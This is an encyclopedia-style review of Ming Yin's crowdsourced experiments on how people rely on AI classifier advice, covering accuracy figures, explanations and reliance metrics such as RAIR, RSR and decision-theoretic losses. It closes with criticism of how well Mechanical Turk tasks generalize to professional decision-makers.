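# Ming Yin's influence on research into appropriate reliance on AI, and criticism of its crowdsourced experiments

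## Ming Yin's experiments on when people follow a model's advice

Ming Yin is an associate professor of computer science at Purdue University who runs experiments on how people use machine learning. She received her doctorate from Harvard in 2017 and was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York before joining Purdue in 2018, according to her Purdue profile page, *Ming Yin*.

Much of Yin's work concerns AI-assisted decision-making, in which an AI system gives a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. For example, a loan officer may look at a computed risk score before deciding whether to approve a loan. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by asking. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's advice. People can rely on a system they don't fully trust, as when a driver complains about a satnav but still follows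 its directions. Reliance is appropriate when people follow advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

The experiments below date from 2019 to 2022 and used a simple kind of AI, a classifier, which sorts each case into one of two categories and displays the answer. Participants could not question it or ask it to reconsider, so the results are about how people treated that kind of adviser.

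### The procedure and its two measures

Most of these experiments use the same task. Participants read about a real person who went to a speed-dating event and predict whether that person wanted to see a particular date again. The profiles come from an earlier study of speed daters, who had written down their answers, so the researchers know which predictions are correct. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) explained that they chose the task because guessing at romantic interest takes no special training, and because dating websites already used machine learning for matchmaking, which made the set-up believable.

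In each case, the participant studies the profile (ages, fields of study, what the speed dater values in a partner, how they rated the date) and makes a first prediction. The participant then sees the model's yes or no and either keeps or changes that prediction. Because the first prediction is recorded before the model's answer appears, the researchers can see whether the advice changed it.

The experiments measure how often people agree with the model and how often they switch to its answer. The agreement fraction is the share of all tasks on which the person's final decision matches the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. Suppose a participant first disagrees with the model on eight of twenty tasks, then switches to its answer on two of those eight and changes nothing else. The agreement fraction is 14/20,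 or 0.70, and the switch fraction is 2/8, or 0.25. Twelve of the fourteen agreements would have happened without the model, so the switch fraction is the better guide to its influence, though neither fraction measures whether the model was right.

In 2019, Yin and her co-authors called both fractions measures of trust. By the definitions above, the fractions measure reliance, and by 2021 Yin was using that word for them in her papers. Participants in the 2019 experiments also rated how much they had trusted the model, on a scale from one to ten.

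### What an accuracy figure does to reliance

People who use a ready-made model often know only one thing about its quality, which is the share of correct predictions it made on test data held out of training. This figure, the model's stated accuracy, may be a poor guide because the cases a model is used on can differ from those in the test. The model's observed accuracy is how often users see it make correct predictions on their own cases. Yin and colleagues wanted to know how much each kind of accuracy matters, and whether stated accuracy still matters once people have observed the model's accuracy themselves.

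Yin and her colleagues ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for small payments. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. In the first, 1,994 participants each made forty predictions about speed daters. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters, and saw a reminder of that figure with every prediction. After twenty predictions, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%, before making the other twenty.

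All participants saw the same forty cases and the same forty model predictions, but they were randomly assigned to read different figures for the model's accuracy. Only the stated accuracy could therefore explain a systematic difference between the groups. If the "95%" model had given better answers during the task than the "60%" one, people might have followed it more because its answers looked more sensible or happened to match what they already thought. The researchers could state these accuracies truthfully because they built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 held-out speed daters, and picked forty cases on which all four gave identical answers.

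People followed the model more when its stated accuracy was high. The effect sizes, in η² (eta squared), were these:

| Measure | η² before feedback | η² after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Eta squared is the share of the total variation in an outcome that goes with a given factor:

η² = (sum of squares between conditions) / (total sum of squares)

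The denominator is the sum of the squared distances between each participant's score and the overall average. The numerator is the same sum, but with each participant's score replaced by the average for their condition. η² therefore ranges from 0, when all conditions have the same average, to 1, when the averages differ but everyone within a condition has the same score. So the stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before feedback, and a little over 1% afterwards.

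All six effects were statistically significant, but with almost two thousand participants even a slight effect will be. An η² of 0.01 is commonly considered small and 0.06 medium. By that standard, the stated accuracy had a moderate influence on people who knew nothing else about the model, and most of that influence disappeared after a single screen of feedback. Before feedback, people who read 60% or 70% behaved much like people who read no figure, and the main difference was between these people and those who read 90% or 95%. After feedback, no two conditions differed reliably in agreement fraction, and the few remaining differences in switching were mostly between 60% and the two highest figures.

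The first experiment also tested whether paying people for accuracy changed how they responded to the model. Everyone received $1.50, and a random half could earn a further 10 cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4. The bonus had no detectable effect on either fraction or on self-reported trust, before or after feedback. At least for sums of this size, this counters the suspicion that people followed the model only because they had no reason to care, though according to the paper, far higher stakes might matter.

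The observed accuracy of 80% was an arbitrary choice, so a second experiment, with 757 new participants, tested two others. One group saw a model that got 55% of the first twenty cases right, and the other saw a model that got all of them right. Within each group, half were told the model's accuracy was 60% and half were told it was 90%. Before feedback, the higher stated accuracy raised reliance in both groups. After feedback, it still raised reliance on the model with the perfect record, but for the 55% model it no longer made a significant difference to either fraction (p = 0.51 for each, where a result below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant).

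Neither experiment could isolate the effect of observed accuracy, because models with different scores had necessarily faced different cases or given different answers. The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, used the first half of the cases to form people's impressions of the model and only the second half to measure their reliance on it. The model scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of them correct. Observed accuracy changed reliance whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the effect was much clearer on switching than on agreement.

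In the third experiment, stated accuracy still made a difference after people had watched the model score 55%, whereas the second experiment had found no effect at that observed accuracy. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because the second experiment compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%, while the third compared 50% and 90%. With fewer than two hundred people per condition on average, an effect could be large enough to detect across forty points but too small across thirty. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results, and none of their conditions tests it. People may also see a 50% model as useless, but not a 60% one, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. It seems safest to conclude that seeing a model perform poorly greatly weakens the effect of its stated accuracy, and to leave open whether it ever eliminates that effect.

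In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after feedback in all ten conditions, even among people who had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95% and then learned that it had managed only 80%. The likely reason is that participants also saw their own scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 (3.4%) had done as well as the model. To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues looked at 176 people who had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy. If people compared themselves with the stated figure, this group should have followed the model less after feedback. They tended to follow it more, which fits a comparison with the observed score. However, people who had read 90% and then saw 55% did not increase their reliance, even when they had scored below 55% themselves. The analysis was exploratory and some subgroups had only 14 or 16 members, so the explanation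 is a good hypothesis more than a finding.

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each prediction, which estimates the chance that this particular prediction is correct. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showed 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers both confidence scores and the model's overall accuracy in the speed-dating task. High confidence scores made people think the model's predictions were more likely to be correct. Before feedback, the high-confidence and low-confidence groups differed in this belief by 0.72 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for one set of predictions and 0.47 for another. But the scores had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model or how much they said they trusted it. The model's stated and observed accuracy affected all three measures.

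### Judging a model with no score to go by

People often can't observe how accurate a model is. A college that uses a model to screen applicants waits years to learn how the admitted students turn out, and never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people decide whether to rely on a model in such cases. Psychologists had found that people tend to discount human advisers who disagree with them, and trust an adviser more if the adviser agrees with them on matters they feel sure about. Lu and Yin suspected that people treat models the same way, assuming their own confident answers are correct and judging the model by whether it agrees with them.

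To find cases on which people feel sure, Lu and Yin ran a pilot study in which 315 workers predicted speed-dating outcomes and rated their confidence. They picked twenty cases on which confidence was high and at least 80% of people gave the same answer. They then scripted three versions of the model, which matched the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases but were all 70% accurate. They could keep accuracy equal because some of the popular answers were wrong. Each time they made the model depart from a correct popular answer, they also made it depart from a wrong one. The three models therefore differed in how often they agreed with participants, but someone who wanted correct answers had no reason to rely on one more than another.

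In the first experiment, 301 people worked through these cases and then ten more on which people in the pilot had felt unsure, all without feedback. The model made the same predictions for everyone on the last ten. People whose model had agreed with them most often relied on it more than people whose model had agreed least often, by 0.34 standard deviations on the agreement fraction and 0.49 on the switch fraction. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable. Reliance rose with earlier agreement both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

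Judging a model by whether it agrees with one's confident answers is a reasonable rule of thumb when those answers are nearly always correct, because a model that contradicts them is probably a bad one. But when a person's confidence is misplaced, a model that shares their errors will seem very accurate to them, and one that could have corrected those errors will seem unreliable.

In a second experiment, with 466 participants, the model matched the popular answer on either 50% or 80% of the first twenty cases and was correct on either 50% or 80% of them. This time, participants learned its overall accuracy before going on. They now relied more on the model when it was more accurate (d = 0.39 for the agreement fraction and 0.32 for the switch fraction), and earlier agreement had no overall effect. When the model was 80% accurate, people who had often disagreed with it seemed to switch to its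 answers slightly more than people who had mostly agreed, but the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people doubt themselves when they learn that a model they often disagreed with is usually right.

A third experiment, again without the score, tested whether it matters which cases people agree and disagree with the model on. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure of lowered people's reliance if they had agreed with it mostly on other cases they felt sure of, but made no difference if they had agreed with it mostly on cases they were unsure of. Lu and Yin worry about the second group, since people who feel unsure may miss a warning sign. The evidence is weaker here than in the other two experiments. To even out the amount of agreement between conditions, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight of the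 first twelve cases. Because participants' own answers decided whether they stayed in the analysis, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.

### Adding explanations

If people lean on such rough cues, a natural remedy is to show them why the model gave its answer. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four common types of explanation with a control condition that had none:

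- Feature importance ranks the pieces of information that matter most to the model across all cases.
- Feature contribution shows how much each piece of information pushed the model towards its answer in the present case.
- Nearest neighbours are similar cases from the past, with their outcomes.
- Counterfactuals describe how the case would have to differ for the model to give the opposite answer.

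Wang and Yin held that a good explanation should help people understand the model, help them notice when it is uncertain, and support calibrated trust, so that people accept its good predictions and not its bad ones. In one of their two tasks, 782 participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in a patch of forest. Each person judged 32 cases in the usual three steps, with the explanation appearing beside the model's prediction. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover.

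On the less familiar task, predicting forest cover, many of the explanations served none of the three purposes. Feature contribution served more of them than the other explanations did when the task was predicting reoffending, which was more familiar. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust even on the reoffending task, which is a little surprising, because they are supposed to resemble the way people explain decisions to one another. The pair's 2022 journal article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, extended the comparison to three experiments and to models of differing complexity. Feature contribution kept its advantage on the more familiar kind of task even when the model was inherently complex.

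Wang and Yin read this as an effect of domain expertise. Participants who have some idea of what makes a person reoffend can check whether the model's reasons are sensible, but most people have no such knowledge to check a list of soil and elevation figures against. This explanation is plausible, but "expertise" here means how much people think they know, and few of those who feel they know about crime have ever assessed a defendant. Participants also probably bring moral views to a task about people that they do not bring to one about trees, so the tasks differ in more than familiarity. Giving the same task to people who know it well and people who do not would be a cleaner test.

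## What appropriate reliance means and what Yin's work contributed to it

Researchers worried about misplaced reliance on machines long before they studied people's use of classifiers. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described misuse, which is relying on automation that performs badly, and disuse, which is neglecting automation that works well. Researchers who study AI advice now usually call these over-reliance and under-reliance. In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See stated the goal in the title of their review, *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance*.

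Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user when the outcome is uncertain. Raees and Papangelis (2026) still define trust that way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

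Yin adopted this vocabulary gradually. In 2019 Yin and colleagues chose "trust" as a keyword and cited neither Parasuraman and Riley nor Lee and See. They used the phrase "appropriate levels of trust" only once, when they suggested that people make some predictions themselves before using a model, to learn how good they are at the task. By 2021 "appropriate reliance" was a keyword of Lu and Yin's paper, which discusses misuse and disuse and draws on decades of automation research. But Rechkemmer and Yin went back to "trust" in 2022, in both their title and their keywords.

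The wording matters because the 2019 measures show how much people followed a model, not whether they followed it when they should have. In the first of those experiments, nearly everyone did worse than the model before feedback and could have raised their score by copying it every time. But they would also have accepted all of its mistakes, which is over-reliance by the usual definition. Whether such copying is appropriate reliance depends on what "appropriate" means, which researchers still disagree about.

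### Following advice and following it well

Suppose a person does 100 yes-or-no tasks with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them. The person's first answer differs from the AI's on 40 tasks, and the AI is right on 30 of those. The person is right on the other 10, since there are only two possible answers. On the remaining 60 tasks they agree from the start, and both are right on 50 and wrong on 10. Working alone, the person would have scored 60%.

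Three hypothetical people begin with those same first answers. Person A switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 30 tasks where the AI is right, and never where it is wrong. Person B switches on 10 of those 30 tasks and on all 10 tasks where the AI is wrong. Person C always takes the AI's answer.

| Measure | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
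| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A and B score the same on the two fractions that Yin used, since each switches on 20 of 40 disagreements and ends up agreeing with the AI on 80 tasks. But A finishes with 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 right answers and B with only 50 + 10 = 60. That is no better than B would have done alone, because B lost a right answer for every one gained. Accuracy distinguishes A from B but not from C, who reached 80% without exercising any judgement.

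The last two rows come from a definition that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Raees and Papangelis report it, reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. This takes two abilities, so Schemmer's group measured each with its own ratio:

RAIR = (times the person switched to the AI's right answer) / (times the person was first wrong and the AI right)

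RSR = (times the person kept their own right answer) / (times the person was first right and the AI wrong)

For A, RAIR is 20/30 and RSR is 10/10. For B, they are 10/30 and 0/10. C accepts all the AI's corrections and all its errors, so C's RAIR is 1 and RSR is 0. Someone who ignored the AI would have a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

Both ratios leave out the 60 tasks on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, includes them and counts any final answer that matches the AI's wrong answer as over-reliance. By that count, A over-relied on 10 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, even though A made all ten mistakes unaided. Schemmer's group excluded such cases because matching answers are no evidence that one influenced the other. But both ratios therefore miss any harm done when the AI confirms a wrong answer that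 an unsure person might otherwise have reconsidered.

Researchers have not settled on either approach. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the traditional view and ten used Schemmer's. The other two followed Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether a technology's dominance over its users helps or harms their decisions.

Calculating RAIR and RSR requires a record of each person's answer before they saw the advice. Yin's three-step procedure produces that record, and the correct answers were also known, so her early experiments collected all the data needed to calculate both ratios, which nobody proposed until 2023. Lu and Yin did part of this analysis in 2021, when they checked separately how people's earlier agreement with the model affected their reliance on correct and incorrect predictions.

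### Judging reliance by the odds

RAIR and RSR score each decision by its outcome, but a person deciding whether to take advice can only judge how likely it is to be right. In the example, the AI is right in three out of four disagreements. If nothing about a task indicated whether the AI was right, the best policy would be to follow it every time, as C does, and be wrong on ten of the forty. The usual definition would count all ten as over-reliance, although C could not have chosen better.

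*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition lacks formal statistical grounding and leads to contradictions. For example, suppose a person D does 100 tasks and initially disagrees with the AI on 40. D switches to the AI's answer on 25 of the 30 where it is right and 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. D scores 77%, above the 60% D would score alone but below the AI's 80%, which suggests that D should have followed the AI more. But 18 of D's 23 errors come from accepting wrong advice, including 10 where D had initially made the same mistake, and only 5 come from rejecting right advice, which suggests that D should have followed the AI less. Guo and colleagues found this conflict in published results. They also object that the definition treats all errors alike, whether the AI and the person were about equally likely to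 be right or the AI was clearly less likely to be.

Their alternative starts with a person's reliance level, which is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

For yes-or-no tasks, this is the same as the switch fraction. Guo and colleagues add a standard to compare it with. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer with the better expected payoff. This decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one. People over-rely if they are above it and under-rely if they are below it.

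A person can have the right level and still do badly, by following the AI on the wrong cases. To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score that anyone with the person's reliance level could have achieved, had they chosen perfectly which advice to take. With R as the ideal decision-maker's score, Rᵐ as the best score at the person's own level, and B as the person's actual score:

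reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Δ is the gap between R and the better of two simple policies: always following the AI or always going with one's own answer. Dividing each loss by Δ expresses it as a share of what careful use of both answers could add.

If the tasks in the example contain enough clues for an ideal decision-maker to tell exactly when the AI is right, the ideal score is 90%, because the person and the AI are both wrong on ten tasks and choosing between their answers can't correct those. The appropriate reliance level is 30/40, or 0.75, and Δ is 90 − 80 = 10 percentage points. The losses below are in percentage points, before division by Δ.

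| | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best score at that level | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Actual score | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Lost through the wrong level | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost through the wrong cases | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A under-relies and C over-relies, with equally bad results. B's level of reliance is no worse than A's, and they differ only in that B switched on the wrong tasks. If the tasks contained no clues, the appropriate level would be 1 and C's policy would be ideal. So how much people ought to rely on the AI depends both on its accuracy and on what they could know about each case.

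Guo and colleagues used this method to re-analyse three well-known experiments. In one, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. In another, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had given people questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal's group suspected over-reliance. Guo's group found that people did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this accounted for very little of their shortfall, most of which came from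 accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

The size of that shortfall is uncertain because, when every case is different, researchers can only estimate what an ideal decision-maker would have known. The main analysis treats the experiment's own data as the full truth, so it assumes the ideal decision-maker could tell apart cases that perhaps nobody could. That can make people's discrimination look worse than it was. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, and their conclusions did not change.

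This distinction helps interpret Yin's results on stated accuracy. An accuracy figure can correct a mistaken belief about how good a model is overall, and so move people towards the right level of reliance. But because the figure is the same for every case, people can't use it to tell which predictions are wrong. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make an accuracy figure easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily lead to better reliance or joint performance.

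In the fake-review experiment, however, people who saw the model's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap explanation, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues think people learned something from the accuracy figure about how the AI's answers relate to the truth. It is hard to see how a constant figure could by itself help anyone tell cases apart. Perhaps people combined it with their own certainty and, knowing the model was good, disagreed with it only when they felt very sure. The heatmap used for comparison may also have distracted people.

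Schoeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Schemmer on the 2023 definition, come closest to a reply. They keep the standard that people should follow each piece of advice if and only if it is right, and present their work as a complement to Guo's. But they agree that how much people rely on an AI is separate from how well they do so. If an AI is right on seven recommendations out of ten and a person follows seven of them, the person's decisions can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven they follow. They cite Lu and Yin's paper as an example of research that looks at reliance without decision quality. This is a little harsh, since Lu and Yin did separate right predictions from wrong ones.

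Schoeffer and colleagues also doubt that the procedure should include a first answer. Many people who work with AI see its recommendation at the outset and never form an independent judgement, and those who do commit to an answer may then cling to it. But without a first answer, researchers cannot directly calculate a switch fraction, RAIR, RSR or Guo's reliance level. When an experiment does record one, Schemmer's ratios are easy to calculate and need no model of an ideal decision-maker. They describe what happened well enough, but an RSR below 1 does not prove bad judgement.

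### Yin's share in the research

Yin did not invent the procedure or the idea of measuring trust by what people do. By 1995, psychologists were studying how a "judge" weighs an adviser's opinion, and research on AI advice has borrowed their set-up, in which people decide both before and after the advice. Yin and colleagues credit experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, including Yin's co-authors Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, with inspiring their design. Lai and Tan also measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations, in a study they presented in January 2019, about three months before Yin's appeared.

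Accuracy was not a new subject either. Ryan Kennedy and colleagues had shown people pairs of models for predicting reoffending and asked which they preferred, and stated accuracy was among the factors that most influenced their choices. Kun Yu and colleagues had studied people using an automated quality monitor on a simulated production line. The users' trust settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy, although nobody had told them what it was. Yin and her co-authors studied both stated and observed accuracy in one set of randomized experiments, and measured what people did as well as what they said. This contribution is narrower than a theory of appropriate reliance, which the 2019 paper does not offer. The paper won an honourable mention at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

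Surveys of the field give a mixed picture of its influence since then. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covered over 100 papers and sorted their tasks by domain. It put speed dating under leisure, with music recommendation and chess. Of the two tasks that Wang and Yin used to compare explanations, it put predicting reoffending under law and civic life, and predicting forest cover under "others".

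Raees and Papangelis looked more closely at measures, and accepted only experiments that took account of whether the advice was right. They excluded those that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 2019 experiments would not have qualified. Of the 22 papers they accepted, they count eight that report the agreement fraction and eight that report the switch fraction, though they list only seven for the switch fraction. Their formulas for both match the ones Yin and colleagues published in 2019, but Raees and Papangelis cite neither that paper nor Lu and Yin's. They refer readers to work by Gaole He and colleagues from 2023 and 2025.

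The fractions are also less widespread than those counts suggest. Of the seven listed papers that report the switch fraction, He, Ujwal Gadiraju and their co-authors wrote five, and Yin co-wrote the other two. The measure has spread beyond the group that used it in 2019, but mainly to one other group in this sample.

Yin's more recent work is better represented. She co-wrote four of the 22 papers, published between 2023 and 2025, on subjects such as group decisions and second opinions. All four report over-reliance and under-reliance, so they distinguish right advice from wrong. Two also report the agreement and switch fractions, and none uses RAIR or RSR.

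## Whether crowd workers on short tasks can stand in for real decision-makers

Studies of reliance on AI usually test amateurs, whichever measure of reliance they use. In 20 of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers from sites such as Mechanical Turk. In about 45% of the papers, the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise, and half listed such choices as a limitation. Lai and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that experts seldom took part, even in studies of decisions that require expertise. They also found that researchers tended to pick tasks with available datasets. Many studied reoffending because defendants' records were easy to get, but few studied the use of AI in hiring, despite public concern about it.

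In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) analyze 56 studies and argue that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decisions. They criticize the research's ecological validity, which is how closely an experiment's task, people and setting resemble the situation researchers want to learn about.

Random assignment gives Yin's experiments strong internal validity. Their ecological validity is low because they use tasks few people face, such as guessing whether strangers want a second date. Even so, an experiment that looks nothing like a hospital can find an effect that occurs in hospitals, provided the differences between the two settings don't alter that effect. Realistic studies can also fail to generalize, since results from one hospital may not hold in another.

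Yin's claims are mostly about differences between conditions, which can carry over from crowd workers to professionals even if the two groups start from different levels of reliance. Suppose crowd workers switch to a model's answer in 30% of disagreements when its stated accuracy is low and in 45% when it is high, while doctors switch in 10% and 25%. An experiment on crowd workers would overestimate how much doctors rely on the model, but it would correctly estimate the effect of stated accuracy, which is 15 percentage points for both groups. If doctors instead switched in 10% of disagreements regardless of stated accuracy, the experiment would be wrong about both.

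Someone who applies these results to a bank or a hospital has to assume four things:

1. Lay participants weigh advice as professionals do.
2. A short task with one yes-or-no recommendation keeps what matters about the real one.
3. A small bonus can represent real stakes.
4. One session can represent months of use.

Yin and colleagues warned in 2019 that their results might not hold where a task requires significant expertise or where the stakes are especially high, as when doctors make life-or-death decisions. They also noted that participants had observed the model only briefly.

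### Lay participants and professionals

Professionals can often check a recommendation against what they know, and may be better at the task than the model, whereas nearly all participants in the first 2019 experiment did worse than the model. Lai and colleagues point out that people may rely on AI more from the start when they find a task difficult, so the results may not carry over to settings where people outperform the AI. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise tend to rely too heavily on AI, especially as tasks become more complex.

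If so, experiments with crowd workers probably overstate how much professionals rely on AI. They may also overstate the effect of stated accuracy, because someone who can judge a recommendation on its merits has less need for an overall accuracy figure. Yin's own work gives some reason to suspect this. Explanations helped people more in predicting reoffending than in predicting forest cover, so what people knew, or thought they knew, seems to have mattered even among crowd workers.

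The objection is much weaker when laypeople are the real users. Yin and colleagues presented their study as being about laypeople, whom they described as increasingly often the end users of machine learning. Someone choosing a match on a dating site has no more training than a crowd worker, so an experiment on experts would be less realistic. Crowd workers are still not a random sample of the public, but it is mildly reassuring that the 2019 participants' self-reported age, gender and education generally made no difference to their trust.

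Laypeople and experts may also come to rely on AI in some of the same ways. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) studied laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, and found that reliance on a simulated assistant was strongly correlated with trust in it at the start of an interaction. This is far from showing that doctors and laypeople respond equally to an accuracy figure.

Another worry is that crowd workers don't pay attention. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of the Mechanical Turk submissions for *Raising the Stakes* (2024) because people had failed attention checks, been distracted or used AI to answer open questions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues excluded far fewer workers in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They used common-sense questions, such as what colour the sky is, and excluded 17 of 200 workers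 from one experiment and 11 of 113 from another. The two teams used different checks, so the higher rejection rate in 2024 doesn't show that workers got worse.

Inattention is more likely to hide an effect than to create one, because people who click at random behave alike in every condition, which brings the averages closer together. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for the differences Yin found, though it could help explain why she sometimes found none. Workers who secretly consult a chatbot are a newer problem, because their first answer, which is meant to be their own, may already contain AI advice.

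### One yes-or-no recommendation

A loan officer can ask for more documents, consult a colleague or put off a decision, whereas Yin's participants could only keep an answer or change it. Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues show how much the format of a task can matter, even when all the participants are crowd workers.

Two experiments compared two types of explanation for a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. One type showed four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people saw the correct fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers use proxy tasks like this to test whether people understand an AI, but people don't normally use an AI to guess its output. In the second, 102 people judged the plates themselves, and 65 of them had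 the AI's recommendations with both types of explanation.

The preferences reversed between the two tasks, with 62% of people predicting the AI's answer preferring the AI that showed similar plates and 63% of people making their own decisions preferring the one that listed ingredients. The ingredient lists were also less useful to the people making decisions. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar plates. Buçinca's group repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Their explanation is that people have to study an AI's reasons to predict its answer, but when making a decision they can skip the reasons and accept the recommendation.

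This only partly applies to Yin's studies, because participants made decisions and never had to predict the model's answer. The finding about preferences is a reason not to rely on what people say about an AI, but the 2019 paper also measured what participants did, and the two kinds of measure agreed.

Another of Buçinca's results is more of a problem for Yin's procedure. When 11 people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, eight preferred similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants think harder. Writing down a first answer may do the same. Buçinca's group cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the computer's. Yin's participants always did this, so they may have treated the model's advice more carefully than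 a user who sees it from the start.

The AI model is often simplified too. Raees and Papangelis count seven papers out of 22 that used a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers scripted. Simulation lets researchers control exactly how often the AI is wrong and in what way, but Lai and colleagues caution that realistic behaviour is hard to script. The models that Lu and Yin scripted in 2021 separated agreement with participants from accuracy more neatly than trained models would. Their experiments showed that agreement affects reliance, but not how often it misleads people in practice, which depends on how often real users are confident and wrong.

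Unlike a classifier that only answers yes or no, a chatbot can justify its advice at length and respond to doubts. According to *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026), a review of research on human–AI interaction, Gaole He and colleagues found in 2025 that interactive explanations, including ones written by language models, increased people's trust and confidence. They also increased over-reliance and left people with a poorer understanding of which information mattered, especially when the explanations were fluent and human-like. Yin's early experiments did not expose participants to fluent prose, so they may understate how readily people accept wrong advice from a chatbot.

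Researchers can add such features without giving up random assignment. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a preregistered, randomized experiment in which 400 people received advice from language models, with different interventions meant to curb over-reliance and under-reliance. Yin has also studied alternatives to a single AI recommendation. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) examined people who could see other people's opinions as well as the AI's. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026), the AI critiques a person's reasoning instead of supplying an answer. This reduced over-reliance but demanded more mental effort.

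It is also much easier in a small, well-defined task than on a hospital ward to give people the information a rational person would need to identify the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can attribute people's errors to bias only if they provide this information. Of 39 studies that claimed to find bias, only ten provided it in at least one condition. The criticism has little bearing on Yin's main results, which concern what raises or lowers reliance and do not depend on whether people were rational. It would apply to anyone who cited those results as proof that people give too much weight to stated accuracy.

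### Small bonuses and real stakes

In Yin's first 2019 experiment, a bonus of at most a few dollars made no detectable difference to reliance, but that is weak evidence of how people behave when they might lose a job or harm a patient. Lai and colleagues cite an argument that researchers can study trust only where people have something to lose.

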